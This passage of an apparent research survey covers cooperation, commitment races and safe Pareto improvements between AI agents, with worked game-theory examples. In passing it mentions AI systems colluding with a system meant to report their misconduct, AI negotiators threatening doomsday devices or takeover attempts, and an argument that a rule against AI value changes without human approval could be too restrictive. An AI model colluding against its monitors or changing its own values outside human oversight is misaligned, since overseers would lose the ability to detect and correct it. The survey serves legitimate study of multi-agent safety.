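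The thresholds also depend on the voting rule. The transparency level measures what a program could learn from a single candidate drawn from the belief, but the programs receive the whole belief. With behavioural signals, the actual program is the only one at distance 0, so it always has the highest probability. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore identify its counterpart at any transparency level above 0. The thresholds apply to programs that vote this way, and cleverer programs might need less transparency.

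The conditions that allow cooperation can also allow unwanted collusion, for example between an AI system and another that is supposed to report its misconduct.

### Cooperating with a similar counterpart

A rough measure of how different two agents are can be enough to support cooperation between them. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two designers each submit a policy, and each policy then receives a single noisy number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might estimate it from signs that the same code produced them.

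In the simplest version, a policy consists of a threshold θ. It cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ and otherwise defects. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise, drawn separately for each player and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both designers choose a threshold of 1. The true difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each side gets 2.

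Suppose that one designer lowers its threshold by a small amount x. Its own chance of cooperating falls by 2x, because the threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. For the counterpart only the difference has changed, so its chance of cooperating falls by x. With the standard payoffs, the deviator gains 2x by cooperating less and loses 3x because the counterpart does too, which leaves it with 2 − x. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it also makes the policies less alike. Both designers therefore do best to keep their thresholds at 1.

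This fits the rule that the counterpart's chance of cooperating must change by more than one third as much as the agent's own. Here it changes by half as much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for noise of this kind, cooperation can be an equilibrium in these threshold policies whenever each player gains at least twice as much from the counterpart's cooperation as it loses by cooperating. Both players must choose the same threshold, which must be above 0 and no higher than the maximum noise. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose thresholds of 0 or less and therefore always defect.

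The designers still have to forecast each other's thresholds. If one chooses 1/2 and the other 3/4, the first cooperates a quarter of the time and gets 1.25, while the second cooperates half the time and gets 0.25. The first would have raised its payoff to 1.5 by choosing 3/4 as well, and the second would have raised its payoff to 1 by choosing 1/2.

The shape of the noise also affects how much cooperation is possible. If the noise follows a bell curve and the benefit from the counterpart's cooperation is exactly twice the loss from one's own, the common threshold cannot exceed the most likely value of the noise, so neither policy can cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

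In principle, a suitable measure of difference can support every individually rational outcome that full transparency can. The proof uses a measure that is 0 for one intended pair of policies and 1 for every other pair, so it works much like a check for identical code and can support even lopsided deals. More natural measures narrow the range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which the effects of the two players' actions add up, as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that copies get the lowest readings, that the measure treats both players alike, and that a high reading gives little information about the other policy. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that is best for both players gives them equal payoffs. Roughly, a player who got less than its counterpart could do better by submitting a copy of the counterpart's policy.

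A similarity score is useful only if it reflects how the agents make the decision at hand. A score based on the companies' shared suppliers, for example, would not change if one company's agent became less cooperative, so that agent could deviate without being detected.

To test whether learning systems can find such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network's action was a function, and its payoff depended on how closely both networks' functions matched one representing cooperation and another representing defection. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The researchers trained the networks in turn, each to maximize its payoff against the other's current policy.

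Networks that started from random settings ended up defecting in essentially all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. Defecting is the best reply to a counterpart that doesn't already reward similarity, so nothing in the training pushed either network towards cooperation. The researchers then gave each network preliminary training to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks, which taught it to cooperate when the difference was low and defect when it was high. Of the 28 pairs that started this way, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

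Simple methods can therefore reach the equilibria, but only if preliminary training first steers them towards cooperation. The pairs cooperated almost fully after this training, then unlearned some of that cooperation. Practice against random networks may also prepare agents poorly for a trained defector, which can look much more like a cooperator than a random network does.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) looks at similarity from the position of an agent already in the game. Let b be the probability that, if the agent switched strategies, its counterpart would make the same switch. Starting from mutual cooperation, an agent that switches to defection gets 0 if the counterpart also switches and 3 if it doesn't, so it expects 3(1 − b). If b is at least 1/3, this is no better than the 2 it gets by continuing to cooperate. Starting from mutual defection,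 an agent that switches to cooperation expects 3b − 1. If b is at most 1/3, this is no better than the 0 it gets by continuing to defect. The threshold is the same as before, with b in place of q − r.

In this version, the agent's choice may be evidence of what the counterpart will do without affecting it. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory counts it, while causal decision theory considers only what the agent's choice brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute because their designers choose policies before anyone measures the difference, so a change of policy changes what the counterpart observes. Similarity also matters less in larger groups. With ten agents and b = 0.95 for every pair, the chance that all nine others would follow a switch is about 63% if they respond independently.

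### Disclosing private information

So far the agent has been uncertain about how its counterpart decides. It may also not know the counterpart's payoffs or strength, in which case the two may fail to reach an agreement even if they can make binding ones. Disclosing this information could solve the problem, but an agent that reveals its strength may also reveal its vulnerabilities. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes that agents disclose their information only if the counterpart is committed not to misuse it.

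In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, two countries dispute territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton use symbols for the payoffs, but the following numbers meet their conditions. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

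| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1's expected payoff from war** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Country 2's expected payoff from war** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An offer of 0.6 would satisfy even a strong country 2, but it would leave country 1 with only 0.4. If country 1 offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and fights when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.68. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war, even though both sides would have preferred a split of 0.3 for country 1 and 0.7 for country 2 to fighting.

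A strong country 2 could try to avoid the war by letting in inspectors. In many settings where parties can prove what they know, everyone eventually discloses it, because those with good news do so first and the rest then look bad if they stay silent. In this example, however, the inspectors would also discover which of two places in country 2's defences is weak. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on the weak place, it gains another 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.4, while if it attacks the other place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it attacks only if it has the inspectors' report. Even if country 2 had secured 0.7 of the territory, the attack would leave it with 0.3, half of what it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

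With conditional disclosure, each country submits a device that reads the other's device before anything is revealed. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is the agreed one, which rules out a surprise attack. A strong country 2 now gets a share of 0.7, compared with its earlier payoff of 0.6, and a weak one gets a share of 0.2, the same payoff as before. Country 1 averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 instead of 0.68.

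Neither country gains by submitting a different device. If country 1 does, country 2 reveals nothing and rejects every offer, so they fight and country 1's average payoff is 0.52. If country 2 does, country 1's device offers it nothing, and country 2 gets at most its payoff from war.

The deal requires inspections that country 2 cannot fool. Country 1 could not rely on country 2's word, because a weak country 2 would much rather have the 0.7 meant for a strong one. Verifiable disclosure removes a restriction in earlier work on commitments under private information. Agents there could not prove their claims, so commitments could support only *incentive-compatible* outcomes, in which nobody gains by lying about its situation.

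DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind. It relies on several assumptions, where a player's *type* means its private information:

- The players have a *common prior*, so they agree on how likely each combination of types was before each learned its own.
- Each player can prove its type to whichever counterparts it chooses, and cannot fake another type.
- A player's device can make both its action and its disclosures depend on the other players' devices.
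- The players can all observe a trustworthy random signal, which lets them carry out joint lotteries.
- Every type of every player expects at least as much from the deal as the others could hold it to if they kept their own information secret from it.

Any outcome, including an efficient one, can then be an equilibrium if the players could produce it and it meets the last condition. A player that deviates gets no information, and the others can share theirs to punish it more effectively.

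The common prior is a strong assumption for agents that have never met, since it excludes the mistaken and conflicting beliefs that subjective equilibrium allows. The result also doesn't determine which deal the countries will aim for. If country 2 is strong, any share between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both sides at least as well off as war. If the countries submit devices designed for different shares, neither device recognises the other and the countries fight anyway.

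Part of this problem comes from requiring an exact match, and DiGiovanni and Clifton relax that requirement by adapting Oesterheld's simulation method. Their program discloses its information and follows the deal if it predicts that the other programs will do the same, and with a small probability ε it goes ahead without checking. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is 1 and ε is 0.01, a deviator can gain at most about 0.02. A program must also be unable to detect whether it is running in a simulation, since otherwise it could follow the deal there and defect in the real encounter. The programs can differ in code, but they must still specify the same deal.

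Reading a program may reveal the information its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment and report only what their devices decided. If a copy tried to send out anything a device had refused to disclose, the environment would delete its contents. Agents from different developers might still not be able to verify each other's devices, in which case a cautious agent would keep its information private.

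## Incompatible commitments and safe Pareto improvements

Two agents can read each other's commitments perfectly and still end in deadlock, because each may have committed to a demand that the other has committed to refuse. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with the *Scheduling Game*, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot:

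| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant is a program that reads the other before choosing. Suppose player 1 expects one of two programs from player 2. With probability q it is an accommodating program, which chooses slot 1 if player 1's code is exactly "always slot 1" and otherwise chooses slot 2. With probability 1 − q it is the stubborn program "always slot 2". Player 1's payoffs are then:

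| Player 1's program | Against the accommodating program | Against the stubborn program | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slot 1 | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| Always slot 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accommodating (yields only to "always slot 2") | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |

Player 1 should insist on slot 1 when q exceeds 1/3 and concede otherwise. A program that reads player 2's code and insists only when that is safe would not work, because its text would differ from "always slot 1" and the accommodating program would therefore not yield to it.

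Player 2 is in the same position. If both put q at 0.5, each expects 1.5 from holding out, so one submits "always slot 1", the other "always slot 2", and both get 0. This is a subjective equilibrium, since each did the best it could given its beliefs. The more a player prefers its own slot, the less confident it needs to be that the counterpart will yield in order to hold out. If that slot were worth 10 instead of 3, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

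### Commitment races

In the Scheduling Game, both players submit their programs at the same time. When an agent can choose when to commit, it may want to do so before learning anything about the other side. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge every action by its expected consequences and disregard how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, even if giving in rewards bad behaviour. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate. Among agents like this, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the rest do, so each wants to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo adds that an agent comes second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time.

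DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning of the other's commitment.

Some invented payoffs show why they might take the risk. Suppose each side gets 50 if neither commits. If only one commits, the other sees the demand in time and settles for 40, leaving 60 for the side that committed. If both lock in their demands, the resulting conflict is worth 20 to each. Let m be the probability that the counterpart has already locked in its demand. Committing now is worth 60(1 − m) + 20m, or 60 − 40m. Waiting is worth 50(1 − m) + 40m, or 50 − 10m. Committing is better when m is below 1/3. If both systems put m at 0.2, each expects 52 from committing and 48 from waiting, so both commit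 and each gets 20.

Each system could try to solve this problem with a conditional commitment, demanding 60% but accepting 40% if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains why the systems might refuse to add such a clause. A counterpart that sees the clause before setting its own demand can demand 60%, knowing the system will back down. With the payoffs above, the clause raises the system's payoff from 20 to 40 if the counterpart has already locked in its demand, but lowers it from 60 to 40 if the counterpart reads the clause first and exploits it. If every counterpart that reads the clause exploits it, adding it helps only when m is above 1/2, and a system that thought m was that high would do better to wait.

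Agents can make incompatible commitments even when they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One punishes anyone who demands more than they would get under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

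The two standards can easily differ. Suppose the systems are dividing a resource, and the second has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system two thirds and the second one third, so that each gets two thirds of what it could have used. If the first system uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second uses the Nash solution, they claim two thirds and one half, which add up to more than the whole resource, and each claim is unfair by the other system's standard.

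One objection is that capable systems would foresee such outcomes and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought things through, even though they would all benefit from thinking longer. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI system may be able to do so by changing its code, and that reputation may restrain such systems less. He is not certain that the problem is big.

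How much an agent gains by committing first depends on whether its counterpart gives in. In the example above, suppose the system knows that the counterpart has not committed, but thinks it might refuse a demand of 60% out of resentment. The system gets 60 if the counterpart accepts and 20 if it refuses, so committing to the demand beats an even split only if the chance of refusal is below one quarter. Agents known to resist such demands would give each other much less reason to race to commit first.

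### Improvements that are safe

A negotiated deal may not prevent deadlock, because each side compares the deal with what it expects to get by insisting. If both players in the Scheduling Game put q at 0.8, each expects 2.4 from insisting. But their payoffs never add up to more than 4, so no deal can give both more than 2 on average. At least one player is overconfident, but each can believe it is the other.

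A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) gets around this by leaving the players' demands as they are and changing what happens when the demands clash. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition, p is the list of programs that the players would otherwise have used, and f is a rule that changes each program in the list. The rule is an SPI if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every list p,

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, and if at least one player does strictly better for at least one list. The improvement is "safe" because it holds whatever the players would have done, so checking it requires no forecast.

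For example, a rule that the players meet at slot 3 only when they would otherwise have chosen different slots is an SPI, because it raises both payoffs from 0 to 1 in those cases and changes nothing in the others. A rule that they always meet at slot 3 would also help two stubborn players, but it is not an SPI because it would lower player 1's payoff from 3 to 1 if player 2 would have yielded.

DiGiovanni sees two main advantages in this approach. The players don't have to agree on what division is fair, and each can keep its original demands. Lowering its demands to avoid conflict would make an agent easier to exploit, and raising them would make conflict more likely. He mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible historical precedent.

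### Delegates who play a harmless version of the game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs for players who can't put probabilities on what will happen. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. The parliaments trust the commissions' judgement but have no idea what they will decide. The game, which they call the *Demand Game*, has these payoffs:

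| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war. If both demand it unarmed, each gets a payoff of 1, but an unarmed country is defenseless against an armed one.

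The parliaments can improve on this by changing the commissions' instructions in two ways. They forbid both commissions to raise an army, and they tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were worth −5 to each side, as a war would be. (They could do this by tying the commissioners' pay to the altered payoffs.) To show that this is an SPI, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions:

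1. They never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions from the game would not change what they choose.
2. Once all dominated actions are gone, they play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

In the original game, refraining with an army does better than either unarmed action, whatever the other country does. By the first assumption, the commissions therefore play as if only the two armed actions existed. The payoffs for those actions are exactly the payoffs that the new instructions attach to the two unarmed ones. By the second assumption, a commission that would have demanded the desert with an army now demands it without one, and a commission that would have refrained still refrains. For the countries themselves, the change works out as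 follows:

| What the commissions decide | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 6 if there would have been a war and otherwise gets what it would have got anyway, so neither parliament needs to know how likely a war was.

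The pretence that an unarmed clash is terrible is essential. If the commissions used the countries' real payoffs, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, getting 1 rather than 0 if the other demanded it too and 2 rather than 1 if the other didn't. Both would then always demand it and get 1, so a country that would otherwise have gained the desert unopposed would get 1 instead of 2.

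Each parliament must also make its instruction depend on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. Both can submit a program that plays the new game if the other program is identical and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits anything else then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that the players can carry out any SPI in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least its minimax payoff.

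The two assumptions are weaker than a forecast of what the commissions will do, but they are still assumptions about behaviour. A representative would satisfy both if it deleted the dominated actions and then chose its move by a fixed rule that depended only on the kind of game that remained. Human commissioners may be less consistent. Schelling showed that the names and setting of actions can affect how people coordinate, and a commission might demand land more readily when no soldiers are at risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest counting any such context as part of the game's description, in which case the second assumption might not apply. They also have to assume that the commissions can't make further commitments.

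Such an improvement may be hard to find in a large game. Deciding whether one exists under these assumptions is *NP-complete*, which means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

### Changes that one player can make alone

In the longer journal version of 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe *unilateral* SPIs, for which only one player has to change its representative's instructions. Two players each deploy a robot, and both robots need a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 is always tempted to steal from it, so robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both of them down. The robots also choose between two projects. Player 1 prefers project 1 and player 2 prefers project 2, but the robots are more effective together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use the same example with these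 payoffs:

| Projects chosen | Robot 1 steals, robot 2 controls access | Robot 1 refrains, robot 2 gives free access |
|---|---|---|
| Both project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Robot 1 on project 1, robot 2 on project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 on project 2, robot 2 on project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

If player 1 binds its robot not to steal, robot 2 does best to stop controlling access, and both players gain whichever projects the robots choose. But the commitment also changes robot 1's incentives for choosing a project. When robot 2 is on project 2, robot 1 used to earn 2 by joining it and 1 by working alone on project 1. Now it earns 3 either way, so it might well insist on project 1. Player 2 could then end up with 3 where it would have had 4. To prevent this, player 1 also instructs its robot to choose between the projects as if the old payoffs still applied.

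Oesterheld and Conitzer give a reason for player 1 to protect player 2 instead of committing to "refrain and work on project 1" and expecting robot 2 to follow. A player often can't count on its counterpart to play a best response to a commitment that forces an unfair payoff on the counterpart. People reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game, and a counterpart may have bound itself to punish such commitments or want a reputation for resisting them. Under an SPI, the counterpart has nothing to resent, because it does at least as well as it would have without the commitment.

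### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A *surrogate goal* uses the same idea against threats. An agent gives its successor an additional goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, so that others will threaten this goal instead of what the agent values.

Suppose a blackmailer demands 20 from a company and threatens to wreck its factory, which would cost the blackmailer 10. The AI system that negotiates for the company gives in 40% of the time, and the blackmailer carries out the threat whenever the system refuses, so the blackmailer's expected gain is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. The company now replaces the system with one that also aims to keep a certain pile of waste paper from being burned. The new system gives in to either threat 40% of the time, but burning the paper would cost the blackmailer only 9.9. Threatening the paper therefore has an expected gain of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 9.9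 = 2.06, so the blackmailer threatens the paper instead of the factory. The company still pays 40% of the time, but when the system refuses, the company loses the waste paper rather than the factory.

The system has to treat the two threats alike. If it gave in less often when the blackmailer threatened the paper, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the factory. If it gave in more often, the company would pay more than before. Under DiGiovanni's definition of this property, *concession equivalence*, the target is as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. In the example, α is 10/9.9, or about 1.01. If the threatener doubts that the target cares about the surrogate, the target can compensate by using a larger α, which lowers the cost of the surrogate threat.

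The target doesn't have to change its preferences as a whole, because a policy for responding to threats is enough. Even so, developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. This seemingly prudent rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach a human.

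Agents can also commit to *simulated conflict*. They bargain with the same demands as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier territorial dispute, a simulation with the same odds as a real war would raise country 1's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.7 and a weak country 2's from 0.2 to 0.3, because neither would suffer the damage of fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a simpler version in which a lottery assigns the territory, and each country's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning a war.

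Both sides have to trust the simulation and be bound by its result, since the loser would still have its army. They also have to bargain as though the war would be real. If country 1 became bolder because defeat no longer meant destruction, country 2 could end up worse off than before.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

These schemes are hard to verify because a counterpart would have to know that a commission really fears an unarmed clash, or that a machine really cares about waste paper. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this seems unattainable when the people with a stake in the decision make it themselves. They therefore study *ex post verifiable* promises, where others can tell from the players' behaviour in the game whether the promises were kept. Courts and the fear of a bad reputation can both enforce such promises.

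The simplest such commitment is a promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call *disarmament*. In their example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them well. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract, and both do better whatever terms they demand.

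Another approach is a *token game*, in which the players write moves on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised to act in the real game according to the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the whole seaway, it provokes international outrage and loses 10. By default, therefore, both claim only the disputed part and choose between announcing the claim and sending the navy.

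Suppose each country expects to be the only one to send its navy, which would earn it 5. No fixed agreement can give both countries more than 3.5, so neither wants one. They can still agree to write "announce" or "navy" on paper and then carry out these lotteries:

| Choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game | What the countries actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 40%: country 1 takes the whole seaway; 40%: country 2 does; 20%: both announce partial claims |
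| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3: country 1 takes the whole seaway; 1/3: country 2 does |
| Only country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 2/3: country 2 takes the whole seaway; 1/3: country 1 does |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2: both announce partial claims; 1/2: both send navies to the disputed part |

A country that takes the whole seaway gets 8 and the other gets −1, so the country that wins the token game averages (2/3) × 8 − (1/3) × 1 = 5. Every payoff in the token game equals 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. The two games therefore have the same structure, and by the second assumption the countries should choose in the token game as they would have chosen in the default game. No outcome is worse for either country than the corresponding default outcome, and most are better for at least one.

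Making the arrangement verifiable means that a clash can no longer be harmless. Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions only had to believe that a clash was terrible, so the countries could make it harmless. In the token game, the countries play for their real payoffs. If a clash on paper had no bad consequences, both would write "navy" more often, so it still has to lead to a real naval conflict half the time.

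For the same reason, token games can't help in the Scheduling Game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game is an SPI in a two-player game where two different payoff pairs that could occur by default are already efficient. Meetings at slot 1 and slot 2 are both efficient, so player 1 would still have to get 3 from the first and 1 from the second. Each player's new payoffs must equal its old ones times one constant plus another. The only such rule that leaves 3 and 1 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so failing to meet would be as bad as before.

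A third kind of promise doesn't have this limitation. If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise to *remap* their default actions, for example by meeting at slot 3 if they would otherwise have missed each other. When all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome is inefficient.

The kinds of promise also differ in how hard it is to work out whether they can produce an SPI:

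| Promise | Difficulty of deciding whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Not to take certain actions | NP-complete |
| To follow a token game, with lotteries | Manageable: the time grows only as a power of the game's size |
| To follow a token game, without lotteries | Manageable for any fixed number of players |
| To remap one player's default actions | NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as an NP-complete problem |
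| To remap all players' default actions | Manageable |

Remapping everyone's default actions is computationally easy, but people can rarely prove what they would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention a player who had planned to copy a public figure's strategy, which others can look up. The proof may be much simpler for a program, since its default behaviour can be part of the code that the other players see.

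### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues build their SPIs from such programs. A *renegotiation program* has two parts. One is a default program, which makes whatever demands its owner would have made anyway. The other is a *renegotiation function*, which takes any outcome of the base game and returns an outcome that is at least as good for every player, and better for someone in at least one case. Given the other players' programs as input, the renegotiation program runs as follows:

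1. **Line 1** checks whether all the other programs are renegotiation programs too. If any is not, the program skips to line 7.
2. **Line 2** works out the default outcome, which is what would happen if all the default programs played against each other.
3. **Line 3** applies every player's renegotiation function to that outcome and checks whether they all return the same result.
4. **Line 4** applies if they do. The program plays its own part of the improved outcome.
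5. **Lines 5 and 6** apply if they do not. The program plays its own part of the default outcome.
6. **Lines 7 and 8** apply if some other program doesn't renegotiate. The program hands the decision to its default program, which responds to the other programs as they stand.

Two renegotiation programs don't run each other in an endless loop, because line 2 runs only the default programs, which are not renegotiation programs. If the default programs always halt against each other, the whole procedure halts too.

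In the Scheduling Game, suppose the default programs are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". Both players add a renegotiation function that turns any mismatch into a meeting at slot 3 and leaves successful meetings unchanged. The check in line 1 succeeds because both programs renegotiate. Line 2 computes the default choices, slots 1 and 2, which would earn each player 0. In line 3 both functions return slot 3, so in line 4 both programs choose it and each player gets 1.

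Suppose instead that player 2's default is the accommodating program. In line 2 it reads player 1's default, "always slot 1", and yields to it. The default outcome is then a meeting at slot 1, which the functions leave unchanged, so player 1 gets a payoff of 3. Player 1 can therefore agree to a fallback without giving up its chance of the best slot.

The improved outcome doesn't have to be peaceful. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if bargaining fails, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, so that the fight doesn't destroy what they are fighting over.

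Line 3 requires the functions to return the same outcome. If player 1's function mapped mismatches to slot 1 and player 2's mapped them to slot 2, the programs would fall back on their defaults and both players would get 0. Some of the original bargaining problem therefore remains.

The guarantee also applies only if players keep the same defaults, and the fallback may give them a reason to change. If every counterpart renegotiates to slot 3, player 1 earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q by holding out for slot 1 and still earns 1 by conceding. Player 1 would then hold out for any q above 0, whereas without the fallback it would concede for any q below 1/3.

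A counterpart that doesn't renegotiate can cause a different problem. Suppose player 2 submits the accommodating program without a renegotiation function. That program yields only to the exact text "always slot 1", and player 1's renegotiation program is a longer text that contains this default. Player 2's program therefore chooses slot 2, while player 1's program runs its default and chooses slot 1. Player 1 gets 0, but would have got 3 by submitting its default alone.

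## When each party would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves nobody worse off, provided that all the parties keep the strategies they would otherwise have used. But if an agent's counterpart sees or foresees that the agent will join one, the counterpart may demand more. Checking that a change is an SPI doesn't require a forecast, but to decide whether to join, an agent has to estimate how its counterpart would bargain if it joined and if it didn't.

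In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, DiGiovanni describes three risks that could make an agent refuse:

- The counterpart joins as well, but bargains harder because a clash will now cost it less.
- The counterpart stays out, and bargains harder against agents that are willing to join.
- Both sides want an SPI but insist on different ones, so they are back to the kind of bargaining problem that the SPI was meant to solve.

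An agent can guard against a counterpart that joins but bargains harder by joining only if the counterpart's demands are no higher than they would have been otherwise. This condition doesn't protect the agent from a counterpart that stays out, because the agent has already revealed that it is willing to join and has no joint arrangement to withdraw from. In that case, whether revealing this willingness is safe depends on how counterparts that stay out respond to it.

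### The non-punishment assumption

DiGiovanni and colleagues handle outsiders by assuming, roughly, that each player is certain no counterpart will treat it worse because it is willing to renegotiate. They state this assumption for renegotiation programs, which keep a default program and accept an agreed improvement if the defaults would produce a bad outcome.

The precise version is easiest to follow with two players, though the paper allows any number. Let p be an ordinary program that player 1 might submit, and let R(p) be a renegotiation program with p as its default. Let s be any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. Suppose that R(p) and s would fail to renegotiate, either because s is not a renegotiation program or because the two renegotiation functions return different outcomes. The *non-punishment assumption* then has two parts:

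1. s takes the same action against R(p) as it would against p.
2. If s is a renegotiation program with default d, and p is a program that player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium, then p takes the same action against s as it would against d.

Given this assumption, player 1 never loses by replacing p with R(p). The proof checks each kind of program that player 2 might submit:

- **s does not renegotiate.** R(p) hands the decision to p, which acts as it would have done anyway. By part 1, s also acts as it would have done against p, so player 1's payoff is unchanged.
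- **s renegotiates, but the two functions disagree.** Both programs fall back on their defaults, so the outcome is whatever p and d produce against each other. If player 1 had submitted p alone, s would have run d against it, and by part 2, p would have treated s like d. The payoff is unchanged again.
- **s renegotiates and the functions agree.** The programs play the improved outcome. A renegotiation function never returns anything worse for either player than the default outcome, which is what player 1 would have got from p alone.

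R(p) does at least as well in every case, so its expected payoff is at least as high whatever probabilities player 1 puts on them. It is strictly higher if player 1 sees any chance of an agreed improvement that raises its own payoff. Otherwise player 1 is indifferent, and DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose that it then chooses to renegotiate because this leaves more opportunities to coordinate. They conclude that for every subjective equilibrium in which some player doesn't renegotiate, there is another with the same beliefs in which everyone does.

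The proof works for any renegotiation function, so it gives the players no help in picking the same one.

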